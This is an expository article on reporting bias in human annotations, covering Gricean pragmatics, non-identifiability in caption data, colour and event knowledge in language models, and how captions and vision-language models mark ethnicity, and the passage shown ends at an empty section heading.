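# Reporting bias in human-written annotations: how leaving the obvious unsaid underspecifies what models learn

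## Why people leave the obvious unsaid, and what a model cannot learn from silence

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is true and how often people say it. Someone who photographs a crowd at a sports ground might post the picture with the caption "at the game today!" but would be very unlikely to write "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field", although the second caption is just as true and describes the picture far better. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of captions to introduce a study of what people omit when they describe images. A friend doesn't need the caption to give the number, because she can count the people in the picture. A model that has to learn what numbers look like from captioned pictures does need it, and hardly any captions of crowds include the number of people.

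An annotation is anything a person supplies as a target for a model to learn from, such as a caption, a tag, a label, or a choice between two answers. Presence (whether a thing is in the image or situation) is separate from mention (whether the annotator said so). When annotators mention some of the things that are present and skip others, a model that has only their annotations cannot distinguish "absent" from "present but not worth mentioning". Its training signal is underspecified, meaning that several different accounts of the world fit the data equally well. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* introduced this sense of "reporting bias" in 2013, applying it to software that gathers general knowledge by counting statements in text, where "murdered" is a more common word than "breathed".

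### Why omission is good communication

The standard account of why people talk this way comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observes that a conversation is usually a joint effort with some shared purpose, and that each party expects the other to contribute whatever the purpose calls for at that moment. He spells this out in four groups of maxims: quantity (give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (the single maxim "Be relevant"), and manner (be brief, orderly and unambiguous). Grice thought these habits were reasonable well beyond talk. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

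The second half of Grice's maxim of Quantity, to say no more than necessary, matters most for annotations. Grice had doubts about it, since saying too much might only waste time, but he also saw that surplus information could mislead a hearer, who may look for a point in it. In his example, a man is asked how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Not having been to prison is presumably true of almost everyone at the bank, but it is still alarming to hear. A caption that calls a banana yellow has a faint version of the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that people draw such inferences all the time and are mostly unaware of it, which helps explain why annotators rarely notice what they have left out.

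Kamath and colleagues apply Grice's maxims to captions. A person captioning a picture of a cat beside a dog could accurately write "a cat left of a dog", but most people would write "a cat and a dog". The longer caption gives more information than anyone asked for, gives one animal undue importance, and doesn't specify whose left is meant. Kamath and colleagues put the undue importance under Quality, though Grice's own concern about excess information being misleading appears under Quantity. Either way, the prediction is that people won't give positions without a reason to.

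Gordon and Van Durme add a second motive, which is that people want to be interesting. People talk about "a blue pencil" and "a man with one leg", but hardly ever about a yellow pencil or a man with two legs. How often people mention something depends not only on how rare it is but also on how much they care about it. They will mention a new acquaintance's brown hair, common as it is, because they care what other people look like, but not a scratch on someone's left bicep, which is rarer but which nobody cares about. So nobody can undo reporting bias just by assuming that whatever goes unsaid must be common.

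What people find relevant also depends on what they are trying to find out. Linguists call the stated or implied question that an utterance answers the "question under discussion". Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, models conversation as a game of questions and answers, in which an utterance is relevant if and only if it addresses the current question. Often nobody has asked that question aloud, and the hearer has to infer it. "At the game today!" answers something like "what have you been up to?", while a head count answers "how many people came?", which few people ask about a friend's photo. Paid annotators usually have no question beyond "describe this image" and little idea who will read the result. If they knew that the photo of a cat and a dog was a picture of somebody's newly adopted cat, as Kamath and colleagues suggest, they would know what to emphasize in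 their description.

The Rational Speech Act model quantifies this trade-off between information and effort. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which a speaker who wants to pick out an object *o* chooses the utterance *u* with probability proportional to exp(β₁ ln P(*o* | *u*) − β₂ cost(*u*)), where P(*o* | *u*) is the probability that a literal-minded listener picks *o* after hearing *u*. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the speaker cares about being understood and about saving effort, respectively. With made-up but plausible values for how well the bare word "banana" fits bananas of different colours, the model's speaker adds the colour 5% of the time for a yellow banana, 71% for a brown one and 96% for a blue one.

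Real speakers show the same pattern, at rates that move around a great deal. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, had Dutch speakers describe one of six objects on a screen so that a partner could find it. The target was always the only object of its kind, so nobody ever needed to give its colour. In the second of two experiments speakers gave it anyway in 75.3% of descriptions when the colour was atypical, and in 14.3% when it was typical. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, ran a similar task with Spanish speakers, who never mentioned a typical colour and mentioned atypical ones only 14% of the time. A second group first read a warning that earlier participants had sometimes been ambiguous. The warning did not refer to colour at all, yet this group named atypical colours 67%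 of the time. (Dutch puts the adjective before the noun and Spanish usually puts it after, which Rubio-Fernández offers as one reason for the gap between the two studies.)

These speakers had a listener to help, and most caption writers do not, so the percentages won't carry over to captions, though the direction of the effect probably will. It is only a tendency. Speakers sometimes mention colours unnecessarily, and they also omit colours the listener needs. In one of their own experiments, Degen and colleagues found people calling a yellow banana just "banana" with other bananas in view, presumably trusting the listener to assume the most typical one.

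### Presence, mention and a thousand bananas

A basic identity of probability ties the two facts together. For any concept, such as "yellow" or "bicycle", and any image:

P(mentioned | image) = P(mentioned | present, image) × P(present | image) + P(mentioned | absent, image) × P(absent | image)

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) states this relation for image labels and builds a classifier on it. The left side is what we observe in the annotations. On the right, P(present | image) describes the picture, while the two probabilities of mention describe the annotators' habits. If annotators never name things that aren't there, the second product is zero, and the probability of a mention is the probability that something is present multiplied by the probability that annotators mention it when it is present. In the paper's example, a Vespa and a bunch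 of bananas are both yellow, but only the Vespa's caption includes the word.

An invented example shows how far this can distort a count. Suppose there are 1,000 photos of single bananas, 900 of them yellow and 100 green, each with one caption. Captioners mention the colour of 2% of the yellow bananas and 60% of the green ones, and never get a colour wrong. "Yellow" then appears in 18 captions, "green" appears in 60, and the other 922 contain no colour. Anyone who estimated the colours of bananas from these captions would conclude that 60 out of 78, or 77%, are green, when the true figure is 10%.

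Correcting for this bias is difficult because different numbers of yellow bananas can produce the same captions. Eighteen mentions of yellow could come from 900 yellow bananas if people mention the color 2% of the time, or from 20 if they mention it 90% of the time. The three invented worlds below all yield exactly the same captions.

| Yellow bananas | Rate of mention | Green bananas | Rate of mention | "Yellow" captions | "Green" captions | No colour |
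|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2% | 100 | 60% | 18 | 60 | 922 |
| 500 | 3.6% | 500 | 12% | 18 | 60 | 922 |
| 20 | 90% | 980 | 6.1% | 18 | 60 | 922 |

Two independent counts cannot determine three unknowns (the share of yellow bananas and two rates of mention). The captions show only that at least 18 bananas are yellow and at least 60 are green, so the number of yellow bananas is between 18 and 940. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identifiable". More data of the same kind doesn't help. A billion captions would fix the shares of "yellow" and "green" mentions very precisely at 1.8% and 6.0%, but the true share of yellow bananas could still be anything from 1.8% to 94%.

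Giving a model the photos as well helps less than one might expect. The model can sort the bananas into 900 of one shade and 100 of another, but the captions show only that the word "yellow" accompanies 2% of the first group. The word could be true of all 900 and rarely mentioned, or it could refer to a detail that appears in only 18 of the photos and is always mentioned. In both cases, the fraction of photos the word applies to, multiplied by how often people mention it when it applies, is 0.02.

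In practice, models trained on images and text handle colour rather well, which is a fair objection to the example. Kamath and colleagues leave colour out of their study because it looks much the same from one object to the next, so a model can learn "yellow" from scooters, where people do say it, and apply it to bananas. This transfer depends on the word having the same visual meaning wherever it occurs. It fails for a word like "before", because a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam.

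### What can break the tie

Captions alone are consistent with too many possible worlds, so working out which one is real takes outside information. One option is to use labels from people who weren't deciding what was worth mentioning. In the banana example, somebody could draw 100 of the photos at random and record the colour of the banana in each. About 90 would be yellow, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This would estimate the share of yellow bananas, which even a billion captions could not do on their own. Misra and colleagues used a similar check with COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs that has both human captions and separate labels for 80 categories of object. Comparing the two shows how often an object is in the picture but missing from the captions. The comparison only covers those 80 categories, however, and because they are all objects, it can't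 show how often captions leave out a colour such as yellow.

Another way is to assume something about how people omit information. If we know that captioners mention yellow 2% of the time, we can divide 18 by 0.02 and recover the 900 bananas. But the answer depends heavily on the rate. At 3%, the same 18 captions imply 600 yellow bananas, and at the 5% from the toy calculation by Degen and colleagues, they imply 360. The 14.3% that Westerbeek and colleagues measured for typical colours gives 126. The rate of zero that Rubio-Fernández found gives no answer, because at that rate none of the 18 captions would exist. Rates of mention vary with the task, the language and the instructions, so an assumption borrowed from one setting can be badly wrong in another, and we can't detect the error from the captions alone.

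Another remedy is to ask annotators directly for what they would otherwise leave out. An annotator who has to answer "what colour is the banana?" will say yellow every time, because the question has made colour the topic. Kamath and colleagues favour this approach, which is direct and doesn't require guessing at anybody's habits. But whoever writes the instructions must already know what people are leaving out, and the same things seem obvious to them as to everyone else.

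### Neighbouring problems

Reporting bias differs from random label noise because the chance of omission depends on what is in the picture, which changes the proportions in the data. Suppose the banana captioners had instead mentioned the colour 7.8% of the time, whatever it was. "Yellow" would appear in about 70 captions and "green" in about 8, so green would make up roughly 10% of the colour mentions, as it should. Random omission reduces the amount of data but preserves the proportions, so collecting more captions repairs it. Misra and colleagues stress that reporting bias depends on the image, since many methods for learning from noisy labels assume that the errors are unrelated to it.

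A biased choice of images is a different problem. If people photograph green bananas because they look odd, even 1,000 perfectly labeled photos would overstate how many bananas in the shops are green. The identity above takes the image as given, so it can't correct for this. In written text the two problems are hard to separate, because the writer chooses both what to write about and what to say about it, and there is no photo to hold fixed.

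Medical researchers use "reporting bias" to mean the selective publication of study results, which has no bearing on captions or labels.

### The models that learn from annotations

Silence in annotations affects each kind of model a little differently. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so it picks up how often people say things. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. One common type, the contrastive model, is trained to match each image in a batch with its own caption. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example. Training pushes a contrastive model to learn a detail only if the detail helps with the matching. If the other images in the batch show dogs and street scenes, the word "banana" is enough to identify the right image, and the colour of the fruit makes no difference.

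Developers train a captioning model to reproduce what people wrote about images, so the better it does this, the more faithfully it copies their omissions. A perfect captioner trained on the invented banana data would call a yellow banana yellow 2% of the time. That is the right behaviour for someone who wants natural captions, but a failure for someone who wants to know what is in the picture.

A reward model learns from a different kind of annotation. People choose between two answers that a model has given to the same prompt, and each choice is recorded as a preference pair. From many of these pairs the reward model learns to score answers, and developers then train another model to produce answers that score highly. The annotator may have preferred an answer because it was correct, shorter or polite, but the preference pair records only which answer they chose.

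## Murder, breathing and the colour of objects in written text

Before neural language models, programs that gathered general knowledge from text relied heavily on counting. One of them, KNEXT, parsed each sentence and turned it into a cautious general claim, such as "a person may have eyes". It extracted claims both that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The natural way to choose between them was to pick the more frequent one, which gives the right answer here, by 327 to 126. Counting works badly for anatomy. KNEXT extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen.

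To measure such gaps, Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in Google's n-gram data, which lists how often short word sequences occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They compared these counts with those from KNEXT, which had extracted 73 million distinct claims from sources including news, books, Wikipedia and blogs. For body parts, they counted the word in the web data only when it followed "his", "her", "my" or "your".

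| Word or phrase | Web text | KNEXT |
|---|---|---|
| head | 18,907,427 | 1,004,300 |
| gallbladder | 17,419 | 991 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

Written text mentions heads more than a thousand times as often as gallbladders, although nearly everybody has one of each. "Murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed", and it is still more common when "inhaled" and "exhaled" are counted with "breathed". KNEXT's output, however, contains more claims about breathing than about murder, at least partly because the program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. So even in the most famous example of reporting bias, which action appears more common depends on how one counts, though neither set of counts is close to the real frequencies.

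Crashes allow a better comparison because the US government publishes real figures for them. In 2006, American motorcyclists crashed once every 122,209 miles, while aeroplanes had one damaging accident every 79.7 million miles. Motorcycles therefore crashed about 650 times as often per mile. Yet web text contained 603,933 mentions of plane crashes and only 269,158 of motorcycle crashes, so a program that used these counts to estimate risk would wrongly judge motorcycles to be safer than planes.

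Gordon and Van Durme picked these examples to show that the distortion exists. They did not estimate how widespread it is, which would require real-world frequencies for many kinds of events and properties. The same kind of mistake can arise without counting. Cyc, a large knowledge base written by hand, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had entries only for famous people from that period.

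### What people report, and what they give away

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what gets into text. Three of them are that people leave out what everyone expects, report unsurprising things anyway if they value them, and pass over trivial things however unusual. An account of a forest fire, for example, will give the number of homes destroyed, but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. Brown hair gets more mentions than red in the n-gram data (594,997 against 382,989), although red hair still gets far more than its share of the population would predict. The fourth hypothesis is that genre affects what gets reported, since sports pages cover matches more thoroughly than crimes. The fifth is that some knowledge hardly ever appears in text, because people have it before they can talk or learn it along with the words themselves. Examples are that solid objects keep their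 shape and that a person who dies is then dead.

The last of these is the most worrying for anyone who wants to learn about the world from text alone. Gordon and Van Durme thought that, at worst, reporting bias might cap how much human knowledge a program could learn that way.

They also suggested where to look for what people leave out. A sentence can take something for granted without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person normally has two legs, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" that people use money to buy things. Other sentences report that an expectation wasn't met. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" evidently thinks that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep at least once a day. An exception such as "the tree had no branches" suggests that most trees have them. Some clues are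 weaker than others. From "a blue pencil", a reader can infer that pencils are probably not always blue, but not what colour they usually are. Reporting bias also affects these clues, since "plane that crashed" is still much more common than "plane that landed".

A remark that the bananas are still green, and so not ready to eat, is a different kind of evidence from counts of "yellow banana" and "green banana". It helps somewhat because it contains an expectation as well as a colour. In 2013 the difficulty was finding enough such remarks and turning them into general claims.

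### Early language models

Counting phrases in text can't show how common something is if the phrase for it never occurs, but a language model can generalize from similar phrases. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether this was enough to overcome the bias in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then among the leading language models. They used published US statistics to estimate how often 20 things happen in a lifetime, from breathing (23,040 times a day) to being murdered (one death in 229). They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared each verb's score with its estimated frequency.

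Overall, the models matched reality less closely than raw counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.94 for Google's n-grams, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. BERT did recover a little of what people leave out, giving breathing a share of 2.0%, against 0.35% in the n-grams and a true figure of 24%. But it also raised the share of murder from 3.0% to 5.2%, when the true share is practically zero.

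This test is hard on language models because one that predicted text perfectly would also reproduce how often text mentions murder, whatever else it had learned about people. Shwartz and Choi accept that the models' scores are not frequencies, but point out that researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility. The result is a good reason not to use the scores this way, but it is weaker evidence about what the models had failed to learn.

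Shwartz and Choi also tested the idea of disappointed expectations. They used COPA, a test set that gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and asks which is more plausible. For example, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether she loses her appetite or pours milk in the bowl. The best model, the largest GPT-2, scored 61%, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. Shwartz and Choi then also had the models score sentences of the form "yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", on the theory that only a plausible outcome is worth denying. Accuracy fell for four of the five models and rose by one point for the other. The models of 2020 handled negation poorly and tended to rate a sentence highly whenever its words were closely associated, such as "onions" and "watering eyes".

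### What colour is a banana?

Colour is easier to study than murder because most objects have a few typical colours and people largely agree on them. Shwartz and Choi had included a colour test, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia sentences, where the most common colour for a banana was green. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They called the resulting dataset CoDa. To catch careless workers, they included spinach in every batch and rejected anyone who did not rate it mostly green. CoDa records what people believe about colours, not counts of actual objects, but the difference is unlikely to matter for carrots and spinach.

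Paik and colleagues sorted the objects into those with a single typical colour (carrots), those with a few (apples) and those that can be any colour (shirts). In Google's collection of digitised books, a colour word came before the name of a single-colour object 5.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for objects with a few colours and 20.3% for those of any colour. This is close to a direct measurement of omission. As one would expect, the more obvious the colour, the less often writers give it. When they do give it, it may well not be the typical one. "Green banana" is more than four times as common in the books as "yellow banana".

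The language models' colour rankings were closer to those in the books than to human judgements. Across versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, their correlation with the ranking in text averaged about 0.63, while their correlation with human judgements was between 0.40 and 0.43. Averaged over all the models, predictions for single-colour objects were slightly further from human judgement than the text itself was, so the models had amplified the bias. The best version of RoBERTa, however, came somewhat closer to human judgement than the book counts did.

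Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, the contrastive model trained on images as well as text. CLIP can't complete sentences, so they trained a small network to predict colours from each model's internal representation of a phrase, and tested it on objects it had not seen. The average correlation with human judgements was 0.64 for CLIP, against 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2, so training on images had reduced the distortion but not removed it.

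Some of that gain may have come from the captions rather than the pictures. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) built a larger test, ViComTe, which covers colour, shape, material, size and which objects appear together. A BERT model they trained from scratch on caption text alone matched human colour judgements better than ordinary BERT. Oscar, a model that had also seen the images, did better again. All the models, including those trained on images, still agreed more closely with the colours in Wikipedia than with those that people gave.

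Zhang and colleagues took most of ViComTe's answers from Visual Genome, a collection of images for which paid workers had made detailed lists of objects and their attributes. For single-colour objects, the most frequent colour in Visual Genome matched the human judgement 80% of the time, compared with 36% for the most frequent colour in Wikipedia. People paid to list attributes evidently write down many obvious ones that encyclopedia writers leave out.

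### Larger models

Zhang and colleagues found that making a model bigger did not help, but their models had at most a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models on the CoDa objects, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Each prompt used the wording "It is known that most bananas have the color", with the object changed each time, and the model's answer was whichever of the 11 colours it gave the highest probability as the next word. The table shows the results for four sizes of GPT-3 when the prompt also contained five worked examples about other objects. The sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI had not published them.

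| Source of the answer | Parameters | Most typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts alone | – | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

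As the models grow, their agreement with both the books and people rises at first. Between Curie and Davinci, agreement with people keeps rising while agreement with the books levels off. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 64.9%. On objects with a single typical colour, where reporting bias should do the most harm, PaLM scored 80.8% and GPT-3 82.3%, against 43.9% for the book counts. The models' scores are probably too low. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's mistakes on these objects and found nine debatable, such as calling mangoes yellow when the workers had said orange, and one clear error, calling picnic baskets red.

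The prompt made a large difference. Without the five worked examples, PaLM's overall score dropped from 64.9% to 42.6%. The examples were about other objects, so they presumably helped by showing the model that it should give a typical colour rather than a noteworthy one. Single words also affected GPT-3's answers. With no examples, it gave the typical colour 55.5% of the time when the prompt was about "most" objects of a kind, 27.3% for "some" and 14.0% for "no", so it had learned more than which colour words tend to appear near an object's name.

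### Unlikely events and impossible ones

More recent work has returned to events, which are closer to the original problem of murder and breathing. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested which sentence in a pair five models rated as more probable. When one sentence was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the models rated the sensible version higher 93% to 98% of the time. When it was merely unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), they did so 74% to 84% of the time, while people scored 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even one with 30 billion parameters fell short of people. Reporting bias is plausibly part of the reason, since people like to write about unlikely events, while impossible ones don't happen and so aren't reported.

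Two studies seem to disagree about how well models make these distinctions. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. The probabilities that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models gave these phrases separated the likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical versions, and predicted how likely people thought each event was. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by pairing a possible event that doesn't fit the topic with an impossible one that does. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer", which is odd but possible, or from "the brake", which is impossible but related to cars. On pairs like this, every model they tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did no better than chance, and many did worse. Further tests on a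 family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters showed no improvement with size.

The disagreement is mostly about what a probability measures. A sentence can be probable because the event is common, because people like to write about it, or because its words belong to one topic. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tried to isolate the likelihood of the event itself. They recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences, such as one probable and one impossible, and averaged the differences to get a direction that separates the two kinds. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked as well as sentence probabilities or better, sometimes by a wide margin, which suggests that the models encoded more about what can happen than those probabilities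 showed. The method also worked on pairs in which topic and possibility conflict, taken from the same collection that Michaelov and colleagues had used.

All these tests need access to a model's probabilities or internal activity, so researchers ran them on open models that the best systems of 2026 overtook long ago. The tests don't measure how often a current assistant gets such things wrong when asked directly. Human annotators give better answers when asked directly, and a model may well do better on a direct question than on a test of the next word.

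### Where the missing facts came from

Kamath and colleagues instead credit large collections of commonsense statements with solving the problem for text, because they supplied what ordinary writing lacks. The colour results suggest that increasing model size also helped. Models within a family generally learn from the same text whatever their size, so the larger PaLM model probably did better because it learned more from the same sentences about bananas, not because it was trained on more of them.

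Liu and colleagues could not establish how the model learned the colours. It may have combined indirect clues of the kind that Gordon and Van Durme listed, or learned that "most" goes with typical colours. It may also have memorised longer passages that state the colour outright, which counts of two or three neighbouring words would miss. In each case, the model could recover the colour from other text even though the phrase "yellow banana" was rare. Scale helped because writers who leave out an obvious fact in one place tend to state or imply it elsewhere. For bananas, that includes recipes, children's books and advice on ripeness, which a large enough model can combine.

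## Descriptions of people: which traits are named and which are assumed

A model can learn that bananas are yellow from recipes and children's books, even if captions rarely mention it. But when a caption leaves out something about a stranger in a photo, there is usually no other text to learn it from. Flickr30K, a dataset often used to train captioning models, has more than 30,000 photos, each with five descriptions written by paid online workers. The workers received no background on the photos, and the researchers who devised this method expected them to describe only what the images show. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) found that the workers often added details that the photos don't show, and also left out some that were plainly visible.

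### Ethnicity in captions

The workers tended to mention a person's ethnicity only when the person was not white. Linguists call this pattern markedness. A marked form adds something to the default to set it apart, as "lioness" does to "lion". Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, trace the idea from the study of speech sounds to the study of society, where the default is usually whatever is typical of the speaker or the dominant group. "Male nurse" and "female surgeon" are marked because they depart from traditional expectations about who does these jobs.

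A single phrase of this kind proves little, because someone who writes about a "girls basketball game", as one Flickr30K worker did, may just be giving a helpful detail. To test for bias, van Miltenburg searched the descriptions for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby", then looked through all 697 photos whose descriptions included the word "baby" and sorted the babies by apparent ethnicity.

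| Baby | Photos | Photos with ethnicity named at least once | Descriptions naming ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 (1.0%) | 5 of 2,520 |
| Asian | 66 | 3 (4.5%) | 9 of 330 |
| Black | 36 | 4 (11.1%) | 8 of 180 |

White babies make up 83% of the babies in the table, but only 5 of the 22 descriptions that name an ethnicity (23%) are about them. The invented banana captions likewise left out the common colour. The counts are small, especially for Asian babies, and the search would have missed other wordings. Most descriptions didn't mention ethnicity, whatever the baby looked like.

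The pattern extends beyond English and beyond descriptions of babies. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared English, German and Dutch descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K photos. The German and Dutch workers called someone white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same photo. The English descriptions contained five exceptions. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, found a similar gap in COCO, whose captions named race for an estimated 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black.

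Workers may also mention ethnicity for reasons other than markedness. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that people in traditional dress, such as Scotsmen in kilts, often wear it to show that they belong to a group. They also suspect that some workers mentioned ethnicity when a photo was dull, because a description that was too general might be rejected. Neither reason explains why workers so rarely wrote "white".

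### Guesses about jobs and families

In one Flickr30K photo, a bald man with his arms crossed and a blond young woman stand looking at each other. One worker described it roughly that way. Three others described a boss or manager talking to an employee, and two of them wrote that the boss was scolding or criticizing her. Nothing in the photo shows that either person works for the other.

Van Miltenburg calls such additions unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six kinds: guesses about activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and job or social status. Workers often assumed that older people near children were their parents, and that men and women together were couples. One worker assumed that a man in a workshop was a graphics designer. Workers also called many dark-skinned people African-American, whether or not the photo came from the United States.

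It is often reasonable to assume that annotators don't name objects that aren't in a photo, but they plainly do name jobs and relationships that aren't there. Collecting several descriptions of each photo helps only if the annotators' guesses differ, and in this example a majority vote would have recorded that the photo shows a boss.

Even "man" and "woman" in a caption can be guesses. Earlier researchers had labelled the gender of people in COCO photos by which of these words appeared in the captions. Zhao and colleagues had online workers judge gender from the photos instead, and compared the results for 5,413 photos. The workers agreed with the caption in 66.3% of cases and contradicted it in 1.4%. In the remaining 32.3% they could not reliably assign a single gender, for example because the person was too small or the photo included both men and women.

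### What captioning models reproduce

Zhao and colleagues then trained six captioning models on COCO. Five never used a racial term. The sixth used racial or cultural terms in 14 captions, and the human captions for 10 of those photos contained no such term. This model wrongly described one group of people as "indians" and one restaurant as "mexican".

The rarity of racial terms in the training captions doesn't fully explain why the other five models didn't mention race. "Japanese" appeared 69 times in the training captions and "soaked" 61 times, yet one of the models never used "Japanese" and used "soaked" six times. Whatever the cause, there was an eighteenfold difference in the training captions, but the models almost never mentioned anyone's race.

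Subtler differences in wording remained. Zhao and colleagues matched photos of lighter- and darker-skinned people in similar scenes and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the captions alone, using 100 common words and no racial terms. Given one caption from each group, the classifier would correctly tell which was which about 62% of the time for human captions and between 63% and 68% of the time for the models' captions, where guessing would give 50%. Only AoANet's margin of error was wholly above that for the human captions, so the other five models may not have widened the difference. Some of the differences seem harmless, such as "road" in place of "street".

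Later models write longer descriptions and do mention race. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) asked six systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Midjourney, for detailed descriptions of 700 photos of people in seven occupations. "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in descriptions of those groups, while "white" was much rarer in descriptions of white people. GPT-4o was a partial exception, because the words most distinctive of its descriptions of Black and Asian people included no racial terms. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the asymmetry had outlasted the systems Zhao and colleagues tested.

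### From silence to association

A contrastive model scores captions instead of writing them, so its defaults show up in which captions score highest for a photo. Wolfe and Caliskan tested CLIP on FairFace, a collection of face photos roughly balanced across seven racial or ethnic groups. For each photo, they compared CLIP's score for "a photo of a person" with its scores for seven captions that named a group, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted the photo as unmarked if the caption without a group scored highest.

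CLIP ranked a caption without a racial label highest for 47.9% of white people, compared with under 17% of Middle Eastern people and 5.0% or less of each of the other five groups. In separate tests with gender and age labels, the unlabeled caption ranked highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women, and for nearly 60% of people in their thirties but under 1% of children under ten. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the racial test on three sets of faces, comparing the unlabeled caption only with the one that named the person's racial group. CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces, while for Black and Asian faces it usually scored the caption that named the group higher.

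Reporting bias could produce this result fairly directly. Training moves CLIP's representation of each photo towards that of its caption. If captions of white people seldom include the word "white", those photos end up close to plain words such as "person". Captions that include "Black" pull photos of Black people towards that word.

But a similar effect could arise if most people in the photos were white, even if captioners named everyone's ethnicity. In a batch with the same mix as the Flickr30K babies, the word "white" would rule out only 17% of the photos, while "Black" would rule out 94%. Learning "Black" would therefore help a contrastive model match photos to captions much more than learning "white" would. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Wolfe and Caliskan could not check how often the captions named each group or how many people from each group were in the photos.

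Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined a public collection of 400 million captioned web images that other developers have used to train versions of CLIP. Their software labelled about 28% of the people it detected as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, and could not assign a group to more than half of the people. How often a word such as "sailor" appeared with images of men or women predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in how strongly models associated that word with either gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of these words appeared with people who were not white. Either or both explanations of the white default in CLIP could therefore still be right.

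Image generators produce people with a specific appearance even when the prompt doesn't describe one. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 images with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Face-analysis software classified 96.4% of the people as white. The models had opposite gender defaults, with Google's producing women 93.7% of the time and OpenAI's producing men 70.6% of the time.

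The baby counts suggest that leaving "white" out of captions can have very little effect on the white default. Of the descriptions that name no ethnicity, 83.6% are of white babies, compared with 83.2% of all the descriptions. A generator trained on these descriptions would learn that an unspecified baby is usually white mainly because most of the babies are. Selective naming matters more when it is frequent. If workers had named the ethnicity of half the Asian and Black babies and none of the white ones, white babies would account for 91% of the descriptions that name no ethnicity.

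Captions also don't explain why two generators would have opposite gender defaults, which presumably depend on other choices by their developers. One possible source of these defaults is the software that rewrites a user's prompt before it reaches the generator. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies the idea of markedness to this step by measuring how much more a rewriter elaborates a prompt that names a country than one that doesn't.

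### Obvious to whom?

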